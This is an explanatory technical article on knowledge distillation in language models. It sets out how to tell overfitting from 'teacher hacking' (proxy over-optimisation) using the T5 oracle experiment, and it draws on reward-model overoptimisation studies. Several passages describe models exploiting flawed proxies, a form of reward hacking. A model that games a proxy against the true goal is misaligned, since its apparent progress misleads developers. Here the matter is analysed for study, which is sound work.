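# Telling overfitting from over-optimisation of the teacher in distilled models

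## How distillation works and how a student can go wrong

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger and more capable, and the student is cheaper to run. Developers of language models use distillation widely. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) lists Gemma 2 and DeepSeek-V3 among the models whose makers relied on it.

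A student can finish distillation worse at the real task than it was halfway through, or it can never become good at it. It may have memorised its training examples or copied the teacher's mistakes along with everything else, or it may be too small to copy the teacher at all. All three causes produce a model that performs badly, so telling them apart requires measurements that differ between them.

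### Next-token probabilities, hard targets and soft targets

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt and the text so far (together, the prefix), the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores *z* into probabilities that add up to one:

p(a) = exp(z_a / T) / Σ_b exp(z_b / T)

*T* is the temperature, normally 1. A higher value flattens the distribution and gives the unlikely tokens more weight.

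Ordinary supervised training uses hard targets, which assign 1 to the token that actually came next and 0 to every other token. Distillation can also use hard targets, taken from text that the teacher wrote. In soft distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture labelled "cat", for which a teacher might put 0.72 on cat, 0.20 on fox, 0.06 on dog and 0.02 on rabbit. From these probabilities the student can learn that this cat looks rather like a fox, which it could not learn from the label alone.

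The idea that wrong answers are informative goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which gave distillation its name. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already compressed groups of models into single ones. On a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton and his colleagues' large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained in the usual way made 146. When they trained the smaller network to match the large one's soft targets as well, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, but only 14 after they raised one parameter, its built-in bias for the answer "3". They chose the value of that parameter on the test set, which makes the second figure look better than it should. Still, the student had trained on no 3s, so what it learned about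 them came from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

Researchers still disagree about why soft targets help. Some think they make the student generalise better, while others think they make it train faster. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, argue for faster training. In the simple models they analyse, a student trained on the teacher's predictions reaches the same solution as one trained on real labels, but with less noise during training, because soft targets average out the randomness in individual labels. Their theorem for unlimited fresh data assumes that the teacher's prediction equals the true average label for each input. Without that assumption, the two students can reach different solutions.

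### The distillation loss

Training on soft targets requires a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which can be computed in two directions. Here, *t* denotes the teacher's next-token probabilities at some prefix, and *s* denotes the student's.

Forward KL: KL(t ‖ s) = Σ_a t(a) · ln( t(a) / s(a) )

Reverse KL: KL(s ‖ t) = Σ_a s(a) · ln( s(a) / t(a) )

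Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the teacher's and student's distributions agree and positive otherwise. Forward KL averages over the teacher's outputs, so it penalises a student for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL averages over the student's outputs, so it penalises a student for giving probability to outputs that have almost none under the teacher. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a teacher distribution that has two peaks and a student that can form only one. Under forward KL the student spreads across both peaks and the valley between them, while under reverse KL it settles near one peak and misses the other. A student able to match the teacher exactly would have the same optimum in either case, so the direction matters most for students too small to do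 so.

The soft distillation loss adds up such a divergence along a whole response. In the form that Tiapkin and colleagues use, it is

L = average over prompts x and responses y of (1/|y|) Σ_i D( s(· | x, y_<i), t(· | x, y_<i) )

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response, y_<i is the part of the response before position *i*, and *D* is forward KL, reverse KL or some blend of the two. With forward KL, minimising this loss is the same as minimising the cross-entropy against the teacher's soft targets (the average of −ln s(a), weighted by the teacher's probabilities). The two differ only by the teacher's own entropy, as Song and Zheng point out, and nothing the student does can change that.

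The loss above contains no ground truth, so it rewards only imitation of the teacher. Hinton and colleagues got their best results by adding a second, lightly weighted term for the correct labels where they had them, which gives the student some training signal from the real task. The loss also compares the student with the teacher only at the prefixes that occur in the training responses. Soft targets remove the sampling noise at each position, but the prefixes are still a finite sample. A student that trains on the same responses for many epochs (passes through the data) can match the teacher closely at those prefixes and badly everywhere else.

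### The teacher is a stand-in

The student should give good answers, and the teacher only approximates those. In a classification task, the ground truth is the set of true class probabilities, for example how often a given kind of picture really shows a cat. For a language model, it is the distribution of responses that a human expert would give. Nobody observes either directly. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) describes the teacher as estimating the true probabilities for the student, and uses this to explain why a more accurate teacher sometimes produces a worse student. Accuracy depends only on the teacher's top answer, but the student copies all of the probabilities, so a teacher can become more accurate while its probabilities become worse estimates overall. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) gives a bound on the student's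 error that grows with the mean squared error between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones.

The common wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A stand-in that tracks a goal under ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once someone optimises the stand-in itself.

The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) repeats a later division of Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. The mildest is imperfect correlation, as when a basketball coach drafts players on height alone. In a more severe one, optimisation pushes into a region where the correlation no longer exists. Machine learning already had a well-studied case of Goodhart's law before anyone looked for one in distillation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language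 models against a reward model, a learned imitation of human preferences, and compared its score with a "gold" score that stood in for the real preferences. Tiapkin and colleagues modelled their distillation experiment on that design, with the teacher in place of the reward model.

Goodhart's law covers both overfitting and over-optimisation of the teacher, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) includes overfitting because performance on the training data is a measure that a model can optimise past the point of usefulness. In distillation, the training examples stand in for the teacher's general behaviour, and the teacher stands in for the truth. A student overfits when it fits the examples in ways that don't match the teacher's general behaviour, and it over-optimises the teacher when it follows the teacher into its errors.

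### Three measurements

It takes three measurements to locate the breakdown.

- **Training loss** is the distillation loss on the examples the student trains on.
- **Teacher distance** is how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's on held-out prompts, which the student never trained on. Some papers call it the proxy metric.
- **True distance** is how far the student's distribution is from the ground truth, also on held-out prompts. Some papers call it the golden metric, and lower is better.

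In overfitting, the student improves on its training examples but gets worse at matching the teacher on unseen examples. In proxy over-optimisation, the student keeps getting closer to the teacher on unseen examples but further from the ground truth. In capacity-limited failure, the student is too small to match the teacher, so its distance from the teacher stays high even on the training data.

| | Training loss | Teacher distance (held-out) | True distance |
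| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy training | Falls | Falls | Falls, then levels off |
| Overfitting | Keeps falling | Falls, then rises | Usually falls, then rises |
| Proxy over-optimisation | Falls | Keeps falling | Falls, then rises |
| Capacity-limited failure | Levels off high | Levels off high | Usually stays high |

The true distance rises in both the second and third rows, so the teacher distance is needed to separate overfitting from over-optimisation. For this reason, Tiapkin and colleagues measure both distances on prompts held out from training. They call proxy over-optimisation "teacher hacking" and formally define it as a rise in the true distance while the teacher distance falls.

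*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) classifies students by their distance from the teacher and from the truth, rather than by how those distances change during training. A student close to the teacher but far from the truth is a "teacher-miss", and one far from both is capacity-limited. A student that steadily approaches a flawed teacher and stops improving at the teacher's level of error can count as a teacher-miss by the paper's thresholds. It does not meet the definition of teacher hacking, because its distance from the truth never rose. The table follows trends because the inquiry began with a complaint about students that get worse. The same flaw in the teacher can cause a student to get worse or to stop improving.

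### An example with two tokens

Suppose only two tokens, A and B, can follow some prefix. A's true probability is 0.7, but the teacher is overconfident and gives it 0.9. The student starts at 0.6 and trains on the teacher's soft target, moving to 0.75 and finally to 0.9.

The forward KL from the teacher starts at 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226. It falls to 0.072 when the student's probability reaches 0.75, and to zero at 0.9. (Reverse KL would start at 0.311 for the same two distributions, so figures for the two directions are not interchangeable.) Judged by forward KL alone, training would appear to have gone perfectly.

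The forward KL from the truth uses the same formula, with the true probabilities in place of the teacher's. It falls from 0.022 to 0.006, then rises to 0.154. Moving towards the teacher brings the student closer to the truth until it reaches 0.7, and every further step takes it away from the truth. The finished student copies the teacher perfectly but is about seven times as far from the truth as the untrained one, which makes this a pure case of proxy over-optimisation.

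The student in this example starts closer to the truth than its teacher, but over-optimisation can occur without that head start. Tiapkin and colleagues mention the head start as the simple case and note that in realistic settings the teacher starts out better than the student. A student that begins at 0.3 has a true distance of 0.339, more than double the teacher's 0.154, yet it still passes the truth at 0.7 on its way to 0.9. If the student ends as an exact copy of the teacher, over-optimisation requires only that the student was at some point closer to the truth than the teacher is.

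Suppose the student is trained on five tokens sampled from the teacher instead of on the probability 0.9. All five tokens will be A 59% of the time. When they are, the training loss is the average of −ln s over those five tokens, and the student can keep lowering it towards 0 by pushing its probability for A towards 1.

| Student's probability for A | Training loss | Teacher distance | True distance |
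| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.226 | 0.022 |
| 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.072 | 0.006 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.144 | 0.778 |

Between 0.75 and 0.90, the teacher distance falls while the true distance rises, which is over-optimisation. Between 0.90 and 0.99, the training loss falls while the teacher distance rises, which is overfitting. A single run can therefore go through both. With five thousand sampled tokens instead of five, the share of A among them would almost certainly be within two percentage points of 0.9, and the student would stop there. This would remove the overfitting but leave a true distance of roughly 0.154.

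(In soft distillation the student receives the 0.9 itself, so this exact accident cannot happen. Overfitting then has to come from the limited set of prefixes, which a table with one prefix cannot show.)

To illustrate a capacity-limited student, we can add a second prompt on which the teacher gives A a probability of 0.3, and make the student so crude that it must use one number for both prompts. With soft targets and forward KL, the best it can do is the average, 0.6. Its teacher distance is then 0.226 on the original prompt and 0.184 on the second, and more training or data won't reduce either. Yet its true distance on the original prompt is only 0.022, much better than the teacher's. When the teacher is wrong, a student that can't copy it may end up closer to the truth, which is why the table has "usually" in its last row. Hara and Hino put students that are far from the teacher and near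 the truth in an unnamed leftover category.

### What the diagnosis is for

The remedies differ, and the wrong one wastes money. An overfitted student needs more data or fewer epochs. A student that has learned its teacher's errors needs a better teacher. In the example above, more responses from the same teacher would only make the student a more exact copy. A capacity-limited student needs more parameters, but Hara and Hino warn that where the teacher lacks some structure of the real task, enlarging the student may hardly reduce its true error.

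Tiapkin and colleagues recommend countering teacher hacking with freshly generated responses, more varied prompts, several responses per prompt and a small number of epochs. These measures are similar to the textbook remedies for overfitting, so if a student recovers when it gets more data, that does not by itself establish which of the two problems it had.

Developers can easily measure training loss and teacher distance, because they have both models. The true distance is harder to measure. In principle, they can track changes in it without knowing the true probabilities if they have enough held-out responses drawn from the ground truth, because the student's average log-loss on those responses equals the forward KL from the truth plus a constant. But for summaries, translations or answers to open questions, the experts whose behaviour the student should match must write those responses,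 for the same kind of prompt and in sufficient number. Developers seldom have such data. Benchmark scores and human ratings give some information about real performance, but they grade single outputs and don't cover the rest of the distribution. An experiment can avoid this problem by using another model, an oracle, as the ground truth and training the teacher on data from it.

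## The T5 experiment with a known ground truth

Tiapkin and colleagues used Flan-T5-XL as their oracle. Google had fine-tuned this 3-billion-parameter member of its T5 family of language models to follow instructions. The experiment treats Flan-T5-XL's distribution of responses as the truth, whether or not a human reader would like its answers. The advantage is that the researchers can compute the oracle's probability for every possible next token and so measure the true distance directly.

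The teachers and students were T5-1.1 models, which belong to the same family but lack the instruction training. The three sizes were small (77 million parameters), base (250 million) and large (800 million). In the main runs, the large model taught the base model.

### Fine-tuning, then distillation

The prompts came from real datasets, but models generated all the responses. For supervised fine-tuning, the oracle generated answers to a fairly small set of prompts, and both the future teacher and the future student trained on them. The researchers kept the checkpoint (saved version) of each model that came closest to the oracle on held-out prompts. Later training did not use the oracle's answers, so the teacher remained an imperfect copy of the oracle.

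In the distillation stage, the teacher generated answers to a larger set of prompts, and the student trained on the teacher's next-token probabilities at each token of those answers. With fixed data, the teacher generated one answer per prompt before training began, and the student trained on the same answers in every epoch.

| Dataset | Task | Prompts for fine-tuning | Prompts for distillation | Prompts per training step |
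| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSum | Summarising news articles | 25,000 | 200,000 | 32 |
| WMT-14 en-de | Translating English into German | 50,000 | 450,000 | 32 |
| Natural Instructions | Following varied instructions | 100,000 | 500,000 | 64 |

The researchers ran distillation for 50 epochs to see long-run behaviour, and they set dropout to zero. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, which discourages memorisation. Training on the same answers 50 times without dropout makes a student more likely to memorise them.

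The settings listed in the paper's appendix don't fully match this description. For XSum, they include 390,625 training steps, which is 62.5 epochs at 32 prompts per step, and 100,000 oracle prompts instead of 25,000. The step counts for the other two datasets do come to 50 epochs. A somewhat longer run wouldn't change how to read the XSum curves, but four times as much oracle data would probably have produced a better teacher, and it's unclear from the paper which teacher the plots show.

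### The definition of teacher hacking

Definition 1 in the paper concerns a sequence of students, one for each point in training. Write p_s^(k) for the student's distribution of responses at point *k*, p_t for the teacher's distribution, ρ for the ground truth, and dist for some measure of distance between distributions. The sequence exhibits teacher hacking with respect to dist if, as k → ∞,

dist(p_s^(k), p_t) decreases while dist(p_s^(k), ρ) increases.

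The definition depends on the choice of distance, so a run could count as teacher hacking under forward KL but not under reverse KL. It also refers to a limit that no finite run reaches, so the researchers apply it to the later part of a 50-epoch run.

They distinguish this from overfitting by whether the student still succeeds by the teacher's standard on held-out prompts. They add that the model fails to generalise to the ground truth in both cases, but for different reasons.

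Definition 1 does not include those reasons. Tiapkin and colleagues say informally that the student improves its imitation by "exploiting imperfections in the teacher", and in their summary for lay readers they say it picks up the teacher's quirks instead of real language skills. But a run satisfies the definition whenever the two distances move in opposite directions, even if nobody has found an imperfection that the student copied. The experiment tests only how the distances move, so the claim that the student copies quirks remains an interpretation.

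To measure a distance, the researchers take held-out prompts, have one model write responses to them, and compare the two models' next-token probabilities along each response:

KL_seq(π, π′) = average over prompts x and responses y written by π of Σ_i KL( π(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π′(· | x, y_<i) )

In the forward-KL teacher distance, π is the teacher and π′ is the student. The true distance uses the oracle as π instead. Both distances are summed over the whole response, so they are much larger than the training loss, which is averaged per token.

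### Why a U-shape counts as evidence

The paper's central plot has the teacher distance on the horizontal axis and the true distance on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis runs from large distances to small ones, so a student moves right as it gets closer to its teacher. Each point is one measurement during training.

When a student's teacher distance and true distance both fall, its line slopes down to the right. If the student starts to overfit, its teacher distance rises again and the line turns back to the left. The line forms a U only if the true distance falls and then rises while the teacher distance keeps falling, which is the pattern in Definition 1.

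Forward KL tracks the student's average log-loss, so as the curve rises on the right-hand side of the U, the student is giving more probability to summaries that the teacher would write and less to summaries that the oracle would write.

For the 800M teacher and the 250M student on XSum with fixed data, Tiapkin and colleagues found a shallow U-shaped curve. The plotted teacher distance falls from about 13 to about 9, while the true distance stays between roughly 18.8 and 19.8. A rise of one full unit in the true distance would mean that the student's typical (geometric mean) probability for a whole oracle-written summary had dropped to 37% of its earlier value, which is a drop of about 3% per token for a 30-token summary. They report no human ratings or standard summarisation scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reader would notice the difference. They also found that the true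 distance stays stable if training stops after one to three epochs.

They smoothed the curves because the raw measurements are noisy, and they mention no repeat runs with different random seeds. This would be a real weakness for a one-unit effect on a noisy measure if it were the only result, but the same pattern appeared in other settings.

On the translation and instruction-following datasets, again with the 800M teacher and the 250M student, the true distance clearly rose on fixed data. The teacher distance fell or stagnated, and the researchers took the absence of a rise as a sign that ordinary overfitting was not occurring. But Definition 1 requires the teacher distance to decrease, so strictly, a student whose teacher distance stagnates while its true distance rises fits neither that definition nor the description of ordinary overfitting.

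The researchers also repeated the XSum run with other losses, including reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats two distributions symmetrically by comparing each with their average. With both losses, the teacher distance kept falling on fixed data while the true distance rose, so the failure isn't specific to forward KL. However, they measured each student only with the divergence that matched its loss, so the runs don't establish whether a student that gets worse by forward KL also gets worse by reverse KL.

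### How far the student was from copying its teacher

In the earlier two-token example, the student ended as a perfect copy of an overconfident teacher, so all of its final error was the teacher's. The T5 student's true distance rose while it was still very different from its teacher, with a teacher distance of about 9 even at the end of the run. Tiapkin and colleagues don't report the teacher's own distance from the oracle, which would show whether the student was ever closer to the truth than the teacher was. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the rise came from the teacher's errors or from errors of the student's own that happen to make oracle-written text less likely.

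Separating these would require a look at which correct choices the student lost and whether the teacher disfavoured them. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) does this in a different setting, on-policy distillation for tasks in which a model takes a series of actions. In on-policy distillation the student writes the responses and the teacher scores each token. The explanation in *Beyond the Teacher* starts from the gradient of forward KL. Using *s* for the student's probabilities, *t* for the teacher's and z_v for the student's score for token *v*,

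∂KL(t ‖ s) / ∂z_v = s(v) − t(v)

Training moves each score against its gradient. If the student gives a token more probability than the teacher does, training lowers that token's score, whether or not the action led to success.

In a student model from the Qwen family, the average probability of actions that the teacher supported rose from 0.80 to 0.89. The average probability of successful actions that the teacher strongly disfavoured fell from 0.36 to 0.12 within five updates. The researchers traced lost tasks to particular actions and found that the teacher disfavoured 92% of them, and that 22 of 25 lost half their probability within five updates. After its peak, the student gained the equivalent of 85.7 tasks by repairing mistakes but lost 100.7 by giving up choices that had worked.

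This is much more direct evidence than a U-shaped curve that a teacher has made its student worse, because it shows what the student unlearned. It also fits the simple case that Tiapkin and colleagues mention, in which the student starts out closer to the truth than its teacher, at least on some decisions. The T5 student probably had few such advantages, because it had learned from the same oracle answers as a teacher three times its size.

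### The reward-model experiment behind the design

The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the gold scores. This gold model, which corresponds to the T5 oracle, also labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

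They then optimised a language model against a proxy in two ways. Reinforcement learning changed the model's weights so that it produced responses with higher proxy scores. Best-of-n sampling left the weights alone, generated *n* responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell. The researchers measured how far the model had moved by *d*, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial model, and fitted the gold score *R* with two formulas:

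Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and β governs how soon the decline begins. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it up to *n* = 60,000, so it was a real prediction. The T5 experiment has no comparable formula for when the true distance will start to rise.

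According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Rafailov and colleagues later found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The paper defines over-optimisation as a regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward, which is Definition 1 with rewards in place of distances.

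According to Tiapkin and colleagues, the essential difference is that they measure progress by how close the student has come to its teacher, whereas the main plots in the reward-model experiment show how far the language model has moved from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton themselves concluded that distance from the start is a poor measure, because reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n did for the same result. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, and that is the earlier plot most similar to the T5 curve.

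Two other differences limit the analogy. A reward model grades whole responses, and a language model optimised for high grades can start to produce kinds of text that the reward model never saw in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton think this is the main reason the gold score fell. They show that if the proxy score were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never turn down. In the T5 runs with fixed data, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote, so training doesn't lead it to text that is unfamiliar to the teacher. Distillation also has an end point, because a student that copies its teacher exactly has the same true distance as the teacher, while the formulas for the gold score fall without limit.

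Fresh data also had different effects in the two experiments. In the reward-model experiment, the scored responses were newly generated throughout, and over-optimisation still happened. In the T5 experiment, the true distance stopped rising when the responses were fresh. If both failures came from optimising against a flawed stand-in, one would expect fresh responses to make a similar difference in each.

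### Detecting the failure without an oracle

A developer who distils a real model has no oracle and can't plot the true distance. Tiapkin and colleagues propose to use the teacher distance instead. With fresh data, they found, the teacher distance falls along a straight line when both it and the number of epochs are on logarithmic scales. A straight line on such axes means a power law (they call it polynomial convergence):

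D(n) = C · n^(−a), or equivalently ln D(n) = ln C − a · ln n

*D* is the teacher distance after *n* epochs, and *C* and *a* are constants. The researchers give no value for *a*. In their XSum plot, *D* falls from about 17.7 after a third of an epoch to about 7.1 after fifty epochs, which suggests that *a* is roughly 0.18. At that rate, doubling the number of epochs reduces *D* by about 12%.

With fixed data, the teacher distance departs from this line when the true distance rises, and it ends near 9 instead of near 7. Tiapkin and colleagues concluded that a developer could detect teacher hacking from the teacher distance alone. They kept this claim in the abstract of the version that appeared in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

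The test requires knowing where the line would have gone with fresh data. A parallel run would show this, but for 50 epochs of XSum the teacher would have to generate 10 million responses instead of 200,000. A developer who had generated that many could simply keep the student trained on them.

The option that takes less compute is to fit a line to the early part of the fixed-data run and extend it. This is partly justified because the student sees every response for the first time during the first epoch, so fixed data are as good as fresh. But the line is fitted to one epoch and extended over the next forty-nine, and an error of 0.02 in the exponent shifts the prediction for epoch 50 by about 8%. That is small compared with the final gap of about 27% on XSum, but the gap is much narrower when it first opens, which is when a warning would be most useful. Tiapkin and colleagues set no threshold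 for how large a departure should count.

Extending the early line also can't distinguish the failure from a student that is too small. Suppose a student is too small to get closer than 5 to its teacher, and its teacher distance on fresh data follows D(n) = 5 + 10 · n^(−0.4). After one epoch the distance is 15. A straight line that continues the slope at that point reaches 5.3 at epoch 50, but the real curve reaches only 7.1, which is 34% higher. That departure is larger than the one in the T5 experiment, although no response was reused and the example assumes nothing about the truth. Comparing with a fresh-data run is safer, because the student's curve would bend in both runs. In the T5 experiment, the 250M student's curve followed a straight line on fresh data, so the student's size can't explain why the curve left the line on fixed data.

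Neither version of the test rules out overfitting. When a student overfits, its teacher distance eventually stops falling and starts to rise, and the student has to leave the line before that happens. When the 77M student's teacher distance rose slightly under the 800M teacher, Tiapkin and colleagues called it overfitting. Even if the distance never rises, a gap between the fixed-data and fresh-data curves is a mild form of overfitting, because it means the student has learned the teacher's general behaviour less well from reused responses than it would have from new ones.

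A more basic objection is that the teacher distance depends only on the student and the teacher, so it can't show how far either is from the ground truth. If we declared the teacher to be the ground truth in the XSum run and left every model and response unchanged, the teacher distance would bend away from the line exactly as before. But the true distance would then equal the teacher distance, so the two couldn't move in opposite directions, and teacher hacking would be impossible by definition. The bend was a reliable sign of teacher hacking in the T5 runs only to the extent that the two happened to occur together with those students, teachers and oracle.

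The test can also miss the failure. The two-token student that learned from the teacher's exact probability moved smoothly to a teacher distance of zero while its true distance rose to 0.154, which can happen without a bend. When Tiapkin and colleagues reduced the variety of prompts, the true distance got worse although the teacher distance hardly changed, so the size of a bend doesn't reliably show how much damage was done.

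Hara and Hino also argue, from their own analysis, that measuring how well a student mimics its teacher isn't enough to detect the teacher's errors during distillation. They recommend assessing the teacher's quality separately. A departure from the line gives a developer reason to get some held-out responses from real experts, or at least to stop and test the student on the task, but it doesn't show whether the developer needs more data, a better teacher or a larger student.

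No independent check of the log–log test seems to have appeared so far, but later papers give reasons to be careful about the reference run. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) reuses the name teacher hacking for a failure in on-policy distillation, where every response is fresh. The student lowers its measured divergence by writing text on which the teacher's predictions come to agree with its own, without reasoning any better. In *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation* (2026), students trained mainly on reverse KL collapsed into a narrow range of outputs, which the researchers interpret as another way of lowering the divergence without learning how the teacher reasons. A healthy-looking curve from student-written responses is therefore weak evidence that the student is healthy. Forward KL on teacher-written responses, as in the main T5 plots, is harder to lower in this way because the student has no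 influence over the text.

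## Fixed and fresh training data: whether the T5 failure is overfitting after all

Tiapkin and colleagues repeated the T5 experiment with different training data but the same teacher. More text from that teacher should help a great deal if the true distance rose because the student memorised particular responses, but it shouldn't help if the distance rose because the student copied the teacher's errors, since the new text contains the same errors.

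### What changed with the data

With fresh data, every prompt got a new response each time it came up. The teacher wrote these responses in one set of runs, and the student wrote them in another, as in on-policy distillation. On XSum, the true distance fell throughout training with both kinds of fresh data and ended near 17. On fixed data, it never got below about 18.8.

The remaining experiments fall between fully fixed and fully fresh data. Each XSum run used 10 million training examples (50 epochs of 200,000), but the number of distinct responses varied widely between runs.

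| Training data on XSum | Different responses | Times the student saw each | True distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, one response per prompt | 200,000 | 50 | Fell, then rose |
| Fixed, half the prompts with 2 responses each, or a fifth with 5 each | 200,000 | 50 | Worse than with all the prompts |
| Fixed, 2 responses for every prompt | 400,000 | 25 | Better |
| Fixed, 3 responses for every prompt | 600,000 | About 17 | Better still |
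| 90% fixed, 10% fresh from the student | 1.2 million | 45 (fixed) or 1 (fresh) | Levelled off |
| 50% fixed, 50% fresh from the student | 5.2 million | 25 (fixed) or 1 (fresh) | Did not rise |
| 10% fixed, 90% fresh from the student | 9.2 million | 5 (fixed) or 1 (fresh) | Almost the same as all fresh |
| All fresh | 10 million | 1 | Kept falling |

In the mixed runs, each training batch came entirely from the fixed set or entirely from the student. Tiapkin and colleagues conclude that as little as 10% fresh data substantially reduces the problem. Over 50 epochs, that 10% comes to a million new responses, five times the size of the fixed set. Student-written responses take less compute to generate than teacher-written ones, though the teacher still has to process them all. Heavy repetition isn't always harmful, since in the run with 10% fresh data the student saw every fixed response about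 45 times and its true distance merely levelled off.

The true distance stays stable for one to three epochs, but this could be due to less training or less repetition, since a short run reduces both. The fresh-data runs resolve the ambiguity, because they had as many training steps as the fixed-data run but no repeated responses, and the true distance did not rise.

The results on prompt variety are less uniform. Using fewer prompts with more responses each made the true distance worse on XSum and on the instruction-following dataset, but had almost no effect on translation. Tiapkin and colleagues suggest that the translation prompts, which are fairly short sentences, had little variety to begin with. Extra responses for every prompt, however, helped more in translation than in instruction following. In their abstract, the researchers call data diversity the key factor in preventing teacher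 hacking, but this holds for all three datasets only if "diversity" includes having more responses to the same prompts.

### Why it looks like overfitting

The true distance rose only after many passes over the same responses. The training loss also fell faster on fixed data than on fresh data, while both held-out distances ended up worse. This is overfitting in the ordinary sense.

The fresh-data runs are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the student got worse by imitating a flawed teacher. If that were the cause, the student closer to the teacher should have ended further from the truth. On XSum, the student trained on fresh data ended closer to the teacher than the one trained on fixed data (a distance of about 7 against about 9), and also closer to the truth.

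Fresh data also gives a better result when the two students are equally far from the teacher. The student trained on fresh data reached a teacher distance of 9 after roughly 14 epochs. Its true distance would then have been about 18, assuming it fell along a straight line on logarithmic scales, as the teacher distance did. The student trained on fixed data was at least 18.8 from the truth throughout training, including when its teacher distance was 9.

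Fresh responses also contain no new information about the oracle. They come from the teacher or the student, and the teacher has the same errors as before. They can only show the student more of how the teacher behaves. So when fresh responses prevent the failure, the student must have learned the teacher's behaviour badly, or at least incompletely, from the fixed ones.

### Why validation against the teacher would miss it

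Tiapkin and colleagues reject the label "overfitting" because the teacher distance on held-out prompts kept falling. Developers normally watch the loss on held-out data and stop training when it starts to rise. A developer who did this on XSum, using distance from the teacher as the loss, would have trained for all 50 epochs.

The runs with fewer prompts are more troubling for such a developer. When Tiapkin and colleagues cut the number of prompts, the training loss and the teacher distance hardly changed, but the true distance got worse. Extra responses in translation and instruction following improved the true distance but only marginally improved the teacher distance. Two students can therefore look almost equally good by every measure that uses the teacher and still differ in how well they match the truth.

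The T5 failure could still be overfitting, because the two forward-KL distances are measured on different text. The teacher wrote the responses for one, and the oracle wrote those for the other. A student could keep improving on typical teacher text while getting worse at matching the teacher on text the teacher seldom writes, in which case only the true distance would rise. Measuring the student's distance from the teacher on oracle-written responses would test this, but Tiapkin and colleagues don't report that measurement.

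Their reverse-KL run, which failed in the same way on fixed data, is a partial test because reverse KL averages both distances over responses that the student wrote. On these responses, the student came to agree more with the teacher and less with the oracle, as expected if it was copying the teacher's errors. But the responses also changed during training, so the student may instead have moved towards text on which the teacher and the oracle disagree more. Either way, the difference in text can't fully explain that run.

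### The perfect copy as a yardstick

Since a perfect copy would have the teacher's own distance from the truth, that distance is a natural line to compare the student's with. Writing ρ(y) for the probability of response *y* under the ground truth, and t(y) and s(y) for its probability under the teacher and the student, the forward-KL true distance splits into two parts:

KL(ρ ‖ s) = KL(ρ ‖ t) + average over responses y drawn from ρ of ln( t(y) / s(y) )

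The first term on the right is the teacher's distance from the truth. The second is zero if the student copies the teacher perfectly. It is positive if the teacher gives true responses more probability than the student does, and negative if the student gives them more. Hara and Hino derive a similar result for squared error. As imitation becomes complete, the difference between the student's true error and its imitation error approaches the teacher's error.

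Suppose the teacher in the XSum run had a distance of 15 from the oracle. The student trained on fixed data never got below 18.8, so it would have been worse than its teacher throughout. Copying the teacher completely would then reduce the student's distance to 15, so the late rise would not be a result of accurate imitation. The student might still have learned some of the teacher's errors before its strengths, but in that case more imitation would correct the problem.

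If the teacher's distance was 20, the student would have been better than its teacher throughout the U-shaped part of the run, and the rise would mean that it was losing this advantage as it became more like the teacher. That would be over-optimisation, as in the two-token example. If the teacher's distance was between the bottom of the U and its right-hand end, convergence on the teacher could explain the rise up to that distance, and the student's own errors would have to explain the rest.

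Tiapkin and colleagues used the teacher's distance, or the log-loss that differs from it by a constant, to choose the teacher's checkpoint. They therefore probably had an estimate of that quantity, but they don't report it.

The fresh-data run gives some indirect evidence, since its student reached a true distance of about 17. If the teacher's distance had been above 18.8, this student would have ended up nearly two units closer to the truth than its teacher, despite having under a third of the parameters and training only on the teacher's predictions after the initial fine-tuning. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the teacher was closer to the truth than the fixed-data student ever was. If so, most of the rise came from the student's own errors, which favours overfitting.

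The teacher distance would also help show whether the fresh-data runs were long enough. After 50 epochs on fresh data, the XSum student was still far from its teacher, at a distance of 7.1. This means that the student's probability for a typical teacher-written summary was about 1/1,200 of the teacher's. At the rate shown in the plot, halving the distance would take about 45 times as many epochs, or about 450 million responses.

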